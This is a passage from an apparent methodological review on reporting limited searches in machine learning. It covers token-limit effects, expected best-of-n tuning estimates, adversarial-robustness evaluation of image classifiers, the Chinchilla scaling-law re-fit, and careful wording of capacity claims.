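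*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) counts answers cut off by the token limit separately from wrong answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, three Qwen models hit the limit in 49 of 450 answers to mathematics problems, so their accuracy could be up to 10.9 points higher without it. Two DeepSeek models hit it in 5 of 300 answers. When the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens, none of the DeepSeek answers were cut off, and of the five that had been, three were now right and two were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, no model hit even the shorter limit, so a limit that is harmless on one test can distort the results of another.

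The scoring rule mattered even more in this comparison. Automatic scoring put the DeepSeek models 7.9 points behind the Qwen models in mathematics. After a panel of language models rechecked some of the answers marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The panel rechecked 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen, so neither figure establishes which models were better.

Token limits also affect the dispute over reinforcement learning, because base models often write longer answers than trained ones. Yang compared the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

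| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

A researcher could have reached any of these three conclusions, depending on the limit they chose. At 8,000 tokens, the trained model did better partly because it finished more of its answers. The limit during training also affects accuracy. The *AceReason-Nemotron* model got worse at first because it had to fit its reasoning into 8,000 tokens. When its developers doubled the limit, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps.

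### Performance as a function of cost

Pass@k shows how performance grows with the number of attempts, but some attempts use more compute than others. Suppose a base model writes 12,000 tokens per attempt and a trained model writes 6,000. The trained model can then make 128 attempts with the tokens the base model uses for 64. If their pass@k curves cross at 50 attempts each, they may cross much later, or not at all, when both models get the same amount of compute. The comparison should also count the compute used to check answers, because making many attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right one.

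For open-ended work, such as making a program run faster, one can plot improvement against spending for an AI agent and for skilled people. Agents often make quick progress and then slow down, while people start slowly and keep going. The spending at which people catch up is the agent's expenditure horizon. For example, suppose people achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,000, while an agent achieves 2% for $500 and 4% for $2,000, then finds nothing more. People need $8,000 to reach 4%, so the expenditure horizon is $8,000.

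A test that stopped at $500 would have shown the agent far ahead, at 2% compared with 0.25%, but not how long its lead would last. The full curve shows where progress stopped under that set-up, although the agent might have got further with better tools or instructions. If the measurements are noisy, the best result so far will keep rising by chance even when nothing has improved, so the experimenter has to measure the final version again. If the agent is still ahead when the money runs out, the test gives only a lower bound on its expenditure horizon.

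## How to run and report a limited search

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers had to learn to interpret failed searches well before anyone tried to store texts in vectors. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The attacker usually keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the image by gradient steps, much as the one-vector experiments adjust a vector. Many researchers proposed defences, and their main evidence was that known attacks no longer found adversarial examples.

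### Failed attacks on image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, which does not remove the adversarial examples. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits the defenders had set.

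Some of these defences passed each image x through a cleaning function g before classifying it. This function gave ordinary attacks no useful gradient for changing the image. Because g(x) is close to x, Athalye and colleagues ran the whole system, including g, but treated g(x) as x when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still produced adversarial examples. Other defences changed each image at random, and for these the team averaged the gradient over many random changes.

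An attacker needs only one adversarial example to show that a defence can fail, so a successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robustness. A failed attack gives no bound, because a defender has to show that no adversarial example exists.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into a checklist and warned that a useless defence could still satisfy every item. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested over 50 published models with four attacks that needed no tuning by hand. All but one were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

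These four attacks have since become a common standard test. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Position* (2025) that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They consider language models even harder to test, partly because an attacker cannot adjust text in tiny steps. People still find better attacks on these models than automatic searches do.

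### What to vary and what to record

A report should plot the result against the search budget, because a single number cannot show whether the search was still improving when it stopped. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the number of steps makes no difference. On common image datasets, most gradient attacks converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some have needed a million. Each point on the plot should come from a complete run, including any final lowering of the learning rate.

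A loss curve that has flattened is still weak evidence of a limit. Croce and Hein ran a standard attack for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, and it tended to level off below the best achievable loss every time. Their own attack, which halves its step size when progress slows, reached a better loss in the same number of steps. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

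Experimenters should also record why each run stopped and report the share that reached the step cap. If most runs reached the cap, the average number of steps mainly reflects the cap, as with the Llama-3.1-8B runs that averaged 9,981 of their 10,000 steps. Recording the reason requires no extra checks, since the program already has to check whether to stop.

The learning rate needs a separate sweep for every model, because a single rate favours the models it suits. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the sweep should continue beyond it. In the learning-rate tests by Tarasov and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-3-4B both stored the most tokens at 1.0, the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have worked better. Each setting also needs several random starts, and the report should give both the best result and the share of successes. Carlini and colleagues mention that at least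 ten starting points have worked well for attacks on images.

More steps and restarts do not help if every run has the same weakness, so a search for a limit should include a second optimiser or a second way of writing the solution. A method that uses no gradients is a good choice because it should normally do worse than a gradient search. If it finds solutions that the gradient search missed, something is wrong with the gradients. Rescaling can reveal the same problem. Croce and Hein attacked a classifier whose raw scores were so large that rounding turned almost all its gradients into zeros. Dividing the scores by a constant changed none of the classifier's decisions but made the attack far more effective.

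The test of success has to match the claim. If the claim is that a model can write out a text, the experimenter should save the vector and have the model generate the text from it. A model that scores 99% under teacher forcing can still produce almost no correct text on its own. Saving the solutions also lets others apply a stricter test later without repeating the search.

If a proved bound exists, it belongs next to the best value found, with a statement of what the bound covers. The gap between the two is the most that a better search could improve the result. A bound can also expose a mistake. For example, if an attacker may change each pixel by half of its range, any image can be turned plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An evaluation that reports high accuracy against this attacker must contain an error.

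### Positive controls

Testing a search on a case with a known solution is the most direct way to find out whether its failures are informative. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to plant such a solution in almost any image classifier.

1. They take an image and draw random variations of it, some well inside the permitted change and some exactly at its limit.
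2. They keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly.
3. They run the original attack on this new classifier. Every variation at the limit is now an adversarial example, so if the attack finds none, it is too weak.
4. They also try about as many random variations as the attack tried, to see how easy the test is.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An evaluation that fails the test gives no reason to trust the defence, but this doesn't prove the defence is bad. The attack may be weak even if the evaluation passes, because planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

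In storage experiments, solutions found by a strong search can serve as positive controls for a weaker one. The plain search on SmolLM2-1.7B clearly fails this control. If no stronger search is available, an experimenter can have the model generate a text from a random vector and then search for a vector that produces the same text. This is probably an easy case, because the text consists of the model's own most probable tokens. A search that fails even this test should not count as evidence of a limit. Experiments that interpret a successful fit also need a negative control, such as a network with random weights.

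### The expected best of n trials

Someone who tries 50 settings will usually report a better result than someone who tries five, even with the same method. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best result after n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. This shows how the result depends on the number of trials and requires no further experiments.

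Suppose that each trial draws its settings at random from a stated range, and let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n trials score at most v. The trials are independent, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ.

Let G(v) be the probability that one trial scores strictly less than v. The best result is then exactly v with probability F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ, and the expected best result is

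E(best of n) = sum over all scores v of v × [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ].

F and G are unknown, so Dodge and colleagues estimate them from the trials already run. F(v) becomes the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) the share that scored below v. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that for n above 1 the resulting estimate is too low on average. It amounts to drawing n scores from the list with the possibility of drawing the same trial twice. Their correction averages the best score over all sets of n different trials. If the B observed scores in increasing order are v₁ to v_B, then v_j is the best score in C(j−1, n−1) of the C(B, n) possible sets, so the estimate is

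sum over j of v_j × C(j−1, n−1) / C(B, n).

When every trial scores either 0 or 1, this is the same as the pass@k estimate in the previous section.

As an invented example, suppose five random learning rates store 200, 220, 250, 300 and 500 tokens. There are ten possible pairs. The best score is 500 in four of them, 300 in three, 250 in two and 220 in one, so the expected best of two trials is

0.4 × 500 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 250 + 0.1 × 220 = 362 tokens.

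| Trials | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 294 |
| 2 | 348 | 362 |
| 3 | 385 | 415 |
| 4 | 411 | 460 |
| 5 | 430 | 500 |

A researcher who ran only one trial would report 294 tokens on average. The fifth trial still adds 40 tokens to the corrected estimate, so further tuning would probably help. However, the five-trial estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single lucky learning rate. Tang and colleagues found that the usual bootstrap method, which resamples the observed trials, gives poor confidence intervals here. With 50 trials, its 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that avoid this problem.

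The same reasoning helps in planning a sweep. The probability that n random trials all miss the best 5% of the settings in the range is 0.95ⁿ. Ten trials therefore have a 40% chance of including one of those settings, and 59 trials have a 95% chance. However, the best settings in the range may still be far from the best possible ones.

The formula assumes random trials, so it does not apply to tuning by hand or to tuners that choose each trial in light of earlier ones. It also cannot predict the result of running more trials. As n grows, the original formula's estimate approaches the best score already observed, even if further trials would have found a better one.

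### Equal tuning in comparisons

Models need equal tuning before they are compared, because which one does better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten tuning trials, while the network had higher expected accuracy with more. They also compared freezing a pretrained language model with fine-tuning it. Freezing, which an earlier study had preferred, did better with budgets between about six hours and a day, but fine-tuning did better with ten days.

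It is often unclear what counts as an equal amount of search for two methods. A trial took 39 seconds for the convolutional network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, on different hardware, so the same number of trials took very different amounts of time. Researchers may also know better ranges to search for a familiar method than for a new one. Reporting the full curves, with both trials and time, lets readers choose the comparison that suits their purpose.

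When two methods are tuned unequally, the comparison is still informative if the one with less tuning does better, since equal tuning would not reduce its lead. If the method with more tuning does better, the extra tuning may be the whole reason. Readers often can't tell which method was tuned more. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range searched.

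### The Chinchilla re-fit

A search can also stop early while someone is fitting a curve to finished experiments. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Their results, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws after a model they trained, influenced the design of many later models. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

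L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An optimiser chose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best matched the observed losses.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the confidence intervals of a published fit were implausibly narrow, so they recovered 240 of the data points from its graph and repeated the fit. The published interval for the exponent relating the best model size to computing power was 0.454 to 0.455. They estimated 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so matching the published precision would have taken 50² × 240, or about 600,000, training runs.

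The original team confirmed the cause. They had averaged the error over the data points instead of adding it up. Averaging does not change which values are best, but it made the error so small that it triggered the optimiser's stopping rule too early. They had calculated the intervals by repeating the fit on resampled data, and those fits also stopped before moving far from their starting values, so their results agreed closely. Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence of convergence, especially if the runs start from the same place.

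The early stop also affected the practical advice implied by the published fit, which was to use about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their other two methods, and the corrected fit also gives about 20. A later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found that the main recommendation holds up well. Using several methods had protected the recommendation from the error in one of them, which is a good reason to run a second search.

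Rounding caused a separate problem. The paper gave β as 0.28, but the fitted value was 0.2849. For 100 billion training tokens, this difference makes the term B/D^β about 13% too large. Anyone who publishes a fitted formula should give enough digits to reproduce its predictions.

### Extending a budget curve

Researchers sometimes extend a budget curve to estimate what a longer search would reach. This is reasonable for a modest distance if every point comes from a complete run, the conditions stay the same, and the formula has already predicted results that were left out of the fit. The estimate is a forecast for that procedure, not a bound on capacity, even if the fitted curve has a ceiling.

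A simple check is to predict the result at the largest budget from the results at smaller ones. Tan and colleagues measured stored bits per parameter after 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 steps. If storage grew by the same amount with every fourfold increase in training, the first two values for the whole model, 3.04 and 3.62, would predict 4.20 for the third, but the measured value was 3.95. The rule also overestimates storage for all five LoRA adapters, so it would be a poor way to estimate storage after a million steps.

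A close fit within the measured range does not guarantee a good forecast beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas for how a language model's loss depends on its size and training data. On one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. When the formulas were fitted to a restricted selection of those runs, the one with the smallest error inside the range had, far outside it, almost four times the error of a closely related formula. The cubic curve for document retrieval could also forecast poorly beyond its measured range.

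A formula fitted to a flat curve cannot predict a sudden late improvement, like the one in the opening section's invented example, without other evidence that a jump is coming. Progress in the one-vector search is also uneven. Tarasov and colleagues describe runs of tokens that need little optimisation, with occasional tokens between them that need much more. A short pause may only mean that the search has reached one of these harder tokens.

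Fitting choices deserve as much detail as the experiments. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to repeat the analysis. It also varied the fitting choices on existing and newly trained models, and showed that they can change the conclusions considerably.

### Choosing the words

The wording of a claim should depend on the kind of evidence behind it.

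| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A solution that others can check | "can", "at least" | "at most" |
| A failed search | "we found no solution within this budget" | "no solution exists" |
| A failed search that passed a positive control | "we found no solution, though the same search found 19 of 20 known ones" | "cannot" |
| A flat budget curve | "did not improve between 10,000 and 40,000 steps" | "has reached its limit" |
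| A comparison with equal tuning | "did better within this budget" | "has a higher capacity" |
| A proof that covers every solution | "cannot", under the stated assumptions | "cannot", without the assumptions |

The largest value a search finds to work shows that the true maximum is at least that large, whereas the smallest value found to work shows that the true minimum is at most that small. "Up to" is best avoided, because "the model stores up to 1,568 tokens" can mean either that someone got it to store that many or that nobody could get it to store more.

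The claim "SmolLM2-1.7B stores 335 tokens in a vector" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret it. With the details that Tarasov and colleagues provide, it could become:

> For each of 50 book passages, we searched for one input vector that would make the frozen model SmolLM2-1.7B reproduce the passage's opening. Success meant that the model ranked every correct token first under teacher forcing. Using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.1, and at most 1,000 steps per added token and 10,000 per text, the search reached 335 tokens on average (standard deviation 61). In a nearly identical set of runs, the last stored token came after 8,825 steps on average, so many runs probably ended at or near the 10,000-step cap, though we do not know exactly how many. A different parametrisation of the same vectors reached 957 tokens on average (standard deviation 142), so the average capacity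 for these passages is at least 957 tokens. We know of no upper bound. We also do not know how much of each text the model would write under greedy decoding.

An abstract has room for only a sentence or two, such as "Under teacher forcing, one vector can make SmolLM2-1.7B reproduce at least 957 tokens of a book passage on average. A plain search reached 335 tokens within 10,000 steps."

### What small groups can afford

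Small research groups can still contribute feasibility results under these rules, because such results don't require a search to converge. A vector that makes a model reproduce a text is a valid solution even if the search stopped after 200 steps. But a longer search could reverse a claim about a limit, or about which of two models has the larger capacity. A group without the compute for a longer search has good reason to make a narrower claim, because the broader one needs the same evidence however little compute is available.

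Most of the rules also require little extra computing. Recording why runs stopped, saving solutions and calculating the expected best of n trials require almost none. Carlini and colleagues ask for a convergence check on "at least a few inputs", so a group with 50 texts could run the search on five of them for 16 times as long and report how much those five results improved.

A comparison within a fixed budget is useful too, as long as the claim includes the budget. Many readers have a similar amount of computing power and want to know which method works best with it. The ranking may hold at larger budgets, as it did for the adapters that Tan and colleagues tested, but a group needs results from at least two budgets to have evidence of that.

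The objection is stronger for groups that suspect a real limit but can run only a weak search. They can report only that they found no solution, which is less likely to attract attention than a claim that the model cannot do the task. They can still help others continue the search by releasing their code, settings and best solutions. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that re-examined the nine image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Such help matters even more for large language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that the cost of attacks will keep many researchers from checking other groups' defences.
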